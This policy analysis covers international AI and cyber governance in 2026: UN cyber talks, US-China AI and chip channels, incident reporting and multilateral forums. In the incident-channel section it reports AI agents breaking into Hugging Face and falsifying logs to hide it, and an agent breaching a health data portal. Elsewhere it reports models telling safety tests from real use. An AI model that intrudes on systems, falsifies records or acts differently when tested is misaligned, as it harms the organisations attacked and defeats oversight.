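Governments met in March 2026 to organise the work and elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair for two years. Russia complained about the informal procedure used to clear her nomination but did not block her. It also argued that member states, not the chair, should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. López named them anyway, and most delegations welcomed her choices at the July plenary, though Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those that still wanted a formal election or explicit consensus.

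The 2025 agreement had given the two groups only broad mandates, one to examine specific security problems and the other to improve countries' capacities. López therefore sent governments a proposed topic on 31 August and arranged an online or in-person "townhall" consultation on it. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the resulting subjects:

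| Group | Subject | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging threats and technological developments affecting critical infrastructure | Australia and Egypt |
| 2 | Basic capacities for protecting critical infrastructure and implementing the agreed framework | Malaysia and the Netherlands |

Critical infrastructure was a sensible place to start, since every government wants to protect its own hospitals and power grids. The topic also lets one group study a problem while the other considers what poorer countries need to deal with it. Both groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether this arrangement works.

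Governments mostly used the July plenary to set out their positions. They discussed ransomware, undersea cables and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, and some asked that the mechanism not duplicate other UN work on AI. They remained divided over whether new rules should be binding. Russia and some other countries wanted legal obligations, while the United States and most Western governments wanted voluntary norms, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). Voluntary norms are quicker to agree on, but a government can ignore them without breaking a treaty. Binding rules would increase the consequences of a violation only if other states could show who was responsible.

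The other main dispute was over who could attend. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that 92 non-governmental organisations applied and that governments blocked 50 of them. Russia alone objected to 43, including think tanks, universities and cybersecurity companies. Hakmeh and Kaspar work for two of the blocked organisations, so they have a stake in the dispute. Kommersant reports Russia's view that some applicants had made politicised statements. It also reports that European states rejected some Russian organisations.

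A single government can keep an organisation out of the plenary without giving a reason. Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the chair can consult informally for up to three months to resolve an objection, but overriding one still requires consensus. Organisations that don't get accreditation can send written comments, and the thematic groups can hear from outside experts. Hakmeh and Kaspar consider this a poor substitute for taking part while delegates negotiate a text. They also point out that rich governments can consult their own companies at home, while poorer ones depend more on hearing from experts at the UN.

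This is awkward for a technology that private companies largely build and operate. The first open-ended group partly addressed the problem in December 2019 by holding a three-day informal meeting, led by the head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency, with companies, researchers and civil society. The Global Mechanism's chair can organise similar meetings, where companies can explain what is technically possible, but governments can ignore the advice.

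### The separate cybercrime convention

States negotiated a binding treaty on cybercrime on a separate track. The subject went to the Assembly's Third Committee, which handles social and human-rights issues, while the talks on state conduct belonged to the First Committee. In November 2018 the Third Committee approved a Russian resolution on cybercrime by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions, according to New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018). Governments still concluded the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024 and later held a signing ceremony in Hanoi.

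The convention helps states investigate crimes and obtain electronic evidence from each other. Keeping it separate meant disputes over self-defence and the law of war did not have to delay it. The subject was also easier in one respect, because governments were making rules mainly for criminals, not for their own military and intelligence services. That probably explains more of the difference than the choice of committee.

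Holding separate negotiations did not prevent every dispute. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules of procedure for future meetings of the UN Cybercrime Convention, largely because they disagreed about how non-governmental organisations would take part. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe proposals to expand the convention before anyone has seen how it works in practice. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia has proposed a much longer list of offences, including extremism and the criminal use of AI. The European Union wants evidence of a gap in existing law before adding any offences.

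China's proposal shows how an issue can move between tracks. Western governments resisted Russia's language on false news in the 2018 resolution on state conduct, and now face a similar idea in the criminal law talks. A government that wants to keep a subject out of international rules therefore has to watch every forum where another state might raise it.

### Broad norms and the problem of checking them

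The 2015 norms have lasted because they describe harmful conduct rather than particular tools. Delegates could therefore discuss AI-assisted attacks in 2026 without first rewriting the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Similar wording might suit an agreement not to use AI models against hospitals. But a limit on training compute has to specify an amount, and a mechanism with a full review every five years might be too slow to keep that limit up to date.

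The norms' effect on behaviour is much harder to demonstrate. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a commentary published before the March meeting, argues that states have not meaningfully changed their behaviour despite decades of consensus documents. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020, even though states have agreed not to knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations. Criminal fraud is an imperfect test of norms written for international security. Nobody knows how many attacks governments have decided against because of the norms, and the UN has no inspectors who could find out.

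The lack of verification also made the talks easier, because governments could accept the norms without opening their networks to inspection or revealing their cyber weapons. The agreement between rival groups is therefore weak evidence that parallel talks could produce a compute limit that requires inspectors to enter data centres.

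## The United States and China: separate channels for AI, trade and chips

The United States and China discuss AI risks in one set of talks and tariffs in another, while the United States decides alone which AI chips China may buy. The two governments disagree sharply over chips, but so far neither has made the AI talks depend on settling that dispute. Moscow once set that kind of condition over missile defence. The AI and trade channels still overlap, because the same two officials lead both sets of talks.

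### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first AI talks grew out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* notes that the two governments described the plan differently from the start. The White House said the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed an AI dialogue only as one of the areas for more cooperation.

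Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) describes the participants as mid-level and says neither country expected a tangible result.

The Americans wanted to discuss advanced AI escaping human control. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. In their public accounts, Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had expressed "a stern stance" on American restrictions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials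 saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States was already limiting China's access to the chips needed to train advanced models.

The two governments did not hold a second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. An AI system could still analyse warning data or recommend a response, provided a person made the final decision, so the commitment is narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that some accounts describe. It also included no means of verification. Even so, the leaders reached it while the chip dispute was unresolved, and Brookings had recommended exactly this commitment as an early success.

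Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. The next AI talks took place 22 months after Lima.

### The trade negotiators take over

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders would launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a narrower "protocol" that would above all keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry, and announced a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment.

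Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks on trade, investment and AI. They brought their trade negotiators, Jamieson Greer and Li Chenggang. Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, and that he wanted them to agree on common goals and threats. Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). Xinhua gave much less detail, and Business Standard's *China, US hold in-depth talks on tariffs, AI issues* pointed out that the agency mentioned issues "relating to AI" without saying what they were.

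Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). By that account, the AI talks are one track in a broader forum on economic relations, but American officials present them as a separate dialogue.

The change of leaders probably made it easier to keep chips off the agenda. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats had one meeting with the Americans and used it to complain about export controls. He Lifeng could raise the same complaint with Bessent in the trade talks, so he had less reason to spend the AI session on it. A vice-premier and a treasury secretary can also get decisions from their presidents quickly. But neither man is an AI specialist or commands any armed forces, and the AI dialogue could end if the trade talks broke down.

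Xi then visited Washington. After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry announced both as well. The two governments' accounts matched more closely in substance than at any time since Lima. China's separate account of the leaders' conversation added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

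The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept writing "artificial intelligence" (Mint). The disagreement matters little, but it shows that the United States may announce more agreement than Beijing will confirm.

### What belongs in which channel

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the SI Dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* also covers his remarks on the two boards. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders had also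 agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which is separate from the AI channel.

| Channel | Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SI Dialogue | AI risks and benefits, the incident channel, exchanges on testing | One session held, a second due |
| Board of Trade | Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods each way | First meeting held, no start date for the cuts |
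| Board of Investment | American companies' access to China, more predictable treatment of Chinese companies | Slow progress |
| Military crisis communications | Contact between the armed forces | Work continuing |
| American chip controls | Which advanced chips China can buy or use remotely | Tightened by Washington alone on 16 November |
| Chinese mineral controls | Exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and others | Suspension of a ban due to expire in late November |

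Neither the United States nor China negotiates its export controls in a dedicated forum, but each country's controls still affect the other's. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the two sides de-escalated before the May summit, with Washington easing some chip controls and Beijing suspending its controls on rare earths and critical minerals. Chips are therefore already part of an informal bargain, but one over minerals and tariffs rather than AI safety.

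The Board of Trade deliberately avoids such subjects. Greer wanted a limited set of goods that the governments could treat as "a class unto themselves" when new trade disputes arose. Sales of soybeans and household goods might then continue undisturbed if Washington imposes another restriction on technology.

### One week in November

The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's Commerce Ministry said a working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

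On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips had been able to rent time on them in overseas data centres, and the rule was meant to stop this. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter.

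Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC). China called the discussion "positive and constructive", and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

The leaders met despite the new chip rule, and Beijing did not cancel the next AI session or the farm talks. In 1983, by contrast, Moscow left the missile talks when NATO deployed its missiles. Separate channels may have helped, since Beijing could object to the rule through its ministries without deciding whether to walk out of a negotiation on the same subject.

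But Xi had other reasons to stay. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to prevent further controls, and that "Trump is Xi's best option". She said Chinese officials blamed the latest curbs on divisions within Trump's administration (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If she is right, Xi would probably have gone ahead with the meeting even if chips and AI had shared a forum.

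The separate channels also involved some of the same people. Bessent was responsible for building trust with China on AI, while his department had helped draft the new restrictions on China's computing power. This overlap might cause trouble later, but it means the American side of the AI dialogue knows what the chip officials are planning.

Nothing that week addressed the chip dispute itself. Greer had kept export controls out of the AI discussion, and the Board of Trade deals only with non-sensitive goods. China can raise the remote-access rule in the general trade talks or with Trump in person, but no track is set up to settle it. There is also no obvious track for American companies' accusations that Chinese firms copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs. Beijing calls the accusations groundless and has promised to retaliate if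 Washington acts against Chinese AI companies.

Trump's remarks that week suggest that he objects to international bodies and rules written by many countries, which leaves room for a deal with one rival. This helps to explain why he accepts an AI dialogue with China. On the day he met Xi, he rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said at a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). But on 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", without saying what they would cover or when the governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

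### Did Xi agree to keep humans in military decisions?

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him wording the commitment in several ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

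These are quite different commitments. If a general orders an offensive and autonomous drones then choose their own targets, the last version allows it because a human launched the operation, but the first appears to require human involvement in each attack. Military planners would need to know which version applied. Bessent also did not say what involvement means, which could range from choosing the target to pressing a button when the system recommends an attack.

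According to the versions of the Chinese readout in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it could just as well refer to civilian models that escape their developers' control. Neither version mentions military decisions. The United States had not published its own readout when Bloomberg reported on the talks the next day.

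The subject probably came up in Shenzhen, given the American delegates' remarks at the autonomous-weapons conference that week. It is much less certain that Xi accepted any of Bessent's formulas. Shenzhen compares unfavourably with the 2024 meeting in Lima, where both governments agreed to a specific sentence about nuclear weapons.

### Should the dialogue include chips?

Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in May 2026 for keeping difficult issues, such as exports of advanced chips, for separate meetings, which he said might "help create a better atmosphere" for the AI talks. Analysts at Brookings had reached a similar conclusion before the Geneva meeting. They expected the Biden administration to refuse to discuss export controls, and warned that American complaints about Chinese surveillance would achieve nothing for the same reason. They feared the two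 sides would use the dialogue to air grievances.

The US-China meetings in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026 fit this argument. The Geneva meeting turned to chips, and no second meeting followed under Biden. The New York meeting kept chips off the AI agenda and led to an incident channel within a week. But other changes could also help explain the better result in 2026. More senior officials took part, and AI agents had by then broken into real organisations, which made it hard for Chinese officials to dismiss the danger as theoretical.

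The argument against separate channels is that talks that exclude compute cannot limit what either country builds. Bessent and He can compare safety tests and warn each other about accidents, but neither would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. To enforce a cap on training, the governments would have to track chips, including those that companies rent in third countries, so the SI Dialogue would have to cover chips, which Washington excluded from it.

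This claim is right about limits on training but too strong in general. Countries can agree to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches without counting chips, and they could promise not to release a model that fails a shared test. Both promises would be hard to check, but compute data would not help much to check the one on nuclear launches.

Keeping the channels separate also rules out exchanging relief from chip controls for inspections of data centres, though Washington currently shows no interest in such a deal. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very,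 very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Adding chips to the agenda now would therefore be more likely to repeat the argument in Geneva than to produce a bargain. But waiting could make a later bargain harder. The most advanced American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them while China tries to develop its own. He believes they are many years behind. If they catch up, Washington will have less to offer in return for inspections, and inspectors will have to rely more on Chinese records of how many chips the country has made.

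RSIS argued after the Geneva talks that AI discussions cannot be isolated from the rest of the US-China relationship. Proposals for redesigning the dialogue accept this to different degrees. Some would include compute, while others would add a layer of technical talks.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel can be useful without any agreement on chips, but it needs more than a telephone line. Someone has to discover the incident, a government has to decide whether to report it, and someone on the other side has to understand the message well enough to act. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

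Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government could learn about an incident from the news or from the other government.

Even a strict reporting rule cannot make a government report an attack it doesn't yet know its country's AI systems carried out. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the attack. OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended. If they had attacked a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing to report during that week, and the Chinese government would have seen an intrusion from American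 systems and had to guess whether it was deliberate. The channel should therefore let each government ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI systems, as well as volunteer warnings.

The governments then need a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's test, but might not meet Chan's if nobody was harmed. With a low threshold, the governments would learn of dangerous behaviour early but have to handle many routine reports. A high threshold would be easier to manage, but the first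 report might arrive after the damage is done.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, since silence could make it look like an attack, but no reason to announce its own cyber operations. If one were detected, it could claim the operation was an accident. The other government would need evidence, such as records of the AI agent's instructions, before believing that explanation.

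This is one reason Triolo thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. These staff would have to judge whether the evidence made sense without revealing too much about their own systems. A full description of how an agent broke into a network could also help the other side break into it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a period of tension would depend on how well the governments protected such information.

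Some cases would be too urgent or too political for technical staff to handle. Sisson says that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word should quickly reach both leaders. The AI channel can have its own staff and procedures, but in such a crisis its staff would need to contact the people responsible for military crisis communications, because an officer who sees an intruder on a military network may not know that it is a runaway AI agent.

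### The second session and the Miami summit

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, spoke to people close to the negotiations and described a Chinese agenda for the November session (玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. The account called for consequences for a government that failed to report, which would go well beyond the usual voluntary confidence-building measures.

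This overlaps with Bessent's plan. The two countries need some idea of how to test a model before they can grade its risks, so an exchange on testing could support the Chinese proposal on classification. But 玉渊谭天 wanted more countries to have a say, while Trump wants guardrails that he and Xi agree between themselves.

The second round of the SI Dialogue had still not taken place when Abiri (2026) wrote about it in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*). It therefore did not coincide with the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, although some reports had expected it to. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November and reported that officials were preparing the session under the trade consultation mechanism (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). No other outlet appears to have confirmed the date.

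Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is their main unfinished business, since they have yet to complete the $30 billion tariff cuts or decide what happens when their truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump has not set a date for the AI guardrails. The new Congress also takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips.

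## The multilateral forums that deal with AI in 2026

The United States and China discuss AI with each other, but most governments discuss it in larger forums that developed separately. These forums have no common mandate or leadership, and governments have not tied progress in one to progress in another. The table lists the main forums as of late November 2026.

| Forum | Subject | Members | United States and China | Legal force | Recent output |
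|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | General, non-military | Open to all 193 UN members | Both can take part | None | Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 session |
| UN scientific panel | General, non-military | 40 experts in a personal capacity | China voted for the panel, the US against | Advisory | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
| AI summit series | General, at first mainly the safety of advanced AI | Invited governments and companies | Both have attended | Voluntary declarations | New Delhi summit, February 2026 |
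| Network of testing institutes | Evaluation | Ten founders (nine countries and the EU) | US only | None | Joint tests of AI agents, 2025 |
| Military AI summits | Military use | 85 countries attended in 2026 | Both attended, neither endorsed the 2026 text | Voluntary | Text endorsed by 35 countries, February 2026 |
| US political declaration | Military use | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | US only | Voluntary | The declaration itself, 2023 |
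| Council of Europe convention | General, defence excluded | European and other signatories | US signed in 2024, China has not | Binding on states that ratify | The treaty, 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | General, mainly development | 29 signatories | China only | Founding agreement, no rules on AI models yet | Agreement signed July 2026 |

### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

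The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary instead of asking governments to negotiate a text.

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers came to the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In written submissions before the session, governments gave priority to building AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits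 reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Egriselda López, one of the two co-chairs, also chairs the UN's new cyber mechanism, so the two processes briefly shared a leader although they have no formal connection.

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). They have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution directs them to hold consultations at which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the nearest the Dialogue comes to a negotiation. The results will feed into a wider review of UN digital policy in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide then whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel, so no Dialogue session after May 2027 is guaranteed.

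The panel has 40 members, with no more than two from the same country or employer. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (United Nations). Russia and China voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in Geneva without making policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the evidence. They also had little choice, since the resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it secures its independence, and that without independence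 the panel is hard to distinguish from the interest groups already in the field. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but disclosure alone does not settle who decides when a conflict is serious.

### The summits and the testing institutes

Britain began the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and further summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo written just before the Paris summit, credits the early summits with the first international declaration on advanced AI safety and with voluntary safety commitments from leading companies. In Seoul, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit. The series had no treaty or permanent secretariat, so the date of the next summit served as the deadline.

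The memo's contributors were already worried that the summits would lose their focus on the most capable AI systems, which no other forum dealt with specifically. France had added subjects such as culture and the future of work to the Paris agenda, and India then called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. A broader agenda gives more countries a reason to attend, but it leaves less time to discuss the most capable systems.

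Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries copied them. In November 2024 ten founding members formed an international network of these institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. Specialists from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise, which tested one of Meta's models for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered AI agents. The network can improve how its members test models, but it cannot require a company to hand one over.

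### Military use

Because the UN Dialogue excludes military AI, governments discuss it elsewhere. The talks in Geneva cover only autonomous weapons. In a separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security*, governments recognised the importance of dialogue "at all levels" but set no limits on military AI.

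The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed text from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the result, and neither the United States nor China did.

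The United States had also issued its own political declaration in The Hague. States that endorse it promise to review whether new weapons comply with the law, test military AI throughout its use and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It gives armed forces a common checklist, but each state judges its own compliance, and the declaration provides no access to other governments' test results.

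### The European convention and the Chinese-led organisation

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding agreement in the table. It requires parties to assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed in September 2024. But the convention excludes national defence and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies, so it does little to regulate military use or the testing of advanced models.

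China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other institutions and agreements in June 2026, before the signing. The five researchers, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recorded who could join each one and how much of its institutional structure was in place. They also scored each one's priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety.

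WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act scored −2. The researchers conclude that WAICO combines three features that no existing organisation does: any state can join, no state has to share particular values, and development comes first. They gave it only one point out of five for institutional machinery because it had no published budget, voting rules or secretariat.

WAICO's position looks less distinctive on a closer reading of the scores. The index adds three priorities and subtracts two, so a body that gave all five full weight would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is also open to all states, and its recommendation on AI ethics scores +1. Whether WAICO is alone in this position therefore depends on whether the cutoff is +1 or +2. The comparison is more convincing on development, which none of the eight Western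 and like-minded bodies makes central to its work.

Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from the Western-led bodies. The list of signatories partly fits this prediction. Speakers at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries had signed, but that few African ones had either. The lack of African signatories is awkward for an organisation meant to help the countries that AI has left behind. Some speakers thought the launch was more about appearances than commitments. That may be true of the first week, but it is too early to judge what China will fund.

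### Is compute covered anywhere?

None of the forums in the table limits, counts or inspects AI chips. The UN resolution mentions computing once, in a paragraph on building "capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session likewise treats computing power as one of the divides that determine which countries can develop AI, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

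This emphasis makes sense for most UN members. The scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves the other 191 members sharing about 10 per cent. A government with almost no advanced chips has more to gain from access than from a cap on training runs it could not afford. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool their equipment and expertise so that they depend less on the United States and China.

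Chips are also the main subject of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors and AI, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Its declaration is not binding. The US government plans to fund a system that checks the origin of chips and minerals and speeds up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. The system's records could one day help a chip registry, but they would cover only goods in transit, not how data centres use them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an older group of 42 states that coordinates export controls, also includes some high-performance computers on its control list. China is not a member of either group.

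Multilateral bodies cover compute only as a resource to share, a supply chain to protect or an export to control. Governments that wanted to limit AI training would have to create a new forum or substantially change the mandate of an existing one.

### How researchers describe the arrangement

Together these forms of cooperation make up a regime complex. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons it might suit AI. Different institutions can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Membership can vary with the subject, so a narrow group can discuss advanced models while the whole UN discusses development. And governments can start with voluntary norms instead of waiting years for a treaty.

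The same paper acknowledges the drawbacks and cites cyberspace as a warning about what happens when the major powers disagree. This is slightly unfair to the UN cyber talks, which eventually merged into one mechanism, but it is fairer as a warning about enforcement, since the talks never produced any enforcement.

In 2025 Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published the first systematic mapping of AI's regime complex, covering more than a hundred institutions. An earlier version, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, describes a new dataset for 2015 to 2024 and four properties to measure: scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are roughly how many institutions there are, how they differ, how much they overlap and whether any has authority over the rest.

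Guey and colleagues conclude that the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and is only weakly differentiated by function. The last finding matters most for the choice between one forum and many, because a division of labour needs institutions that do different jobs, and the mapping suggests that many do similar ones. But the mapping stops before the UN panel began work and before China proposed WAICO. The number of institutions is also a poor measure of their importance, since a small ethics body and a treaty can each count as one.

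### One subject in several forums: model testing

The forums overlap in model testing but are beginning to divide the work. The scientific groundwork comes from two reports that cover much the same risks. The summit countries commissioned one at Bletchley, and its second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The other report comes from the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs. He also chairs the group behind the first report.

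Both reports found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The summit report also found that models were learning to tell a safety test from real use, which makes test results less reliable (BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Some repetition between the reports is useful because a government that distrusts the Bletchley group as a rich countries' club may accept the same finding from a panel that the General Assembly appointed.

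The overlap in test methods is more of a problem. The network of institutes develops them jointly, without China. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, organised a summit in Geneva that included a workshop on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models. At the same summit, a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. Two groups may catch mistakes that one would miss. But if their methods diverge, a developer could pass the tests in one market and have to start again in another, and governments would have trouble comparing warnings about the same model.

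Reporting of results has gone somewhat better. The G7's Hiroshima process asks companies to describe how they identify and manage risks. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes this framework as a base for other measures and says it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A company could use much of the same information for both. G7 ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in their June texts.

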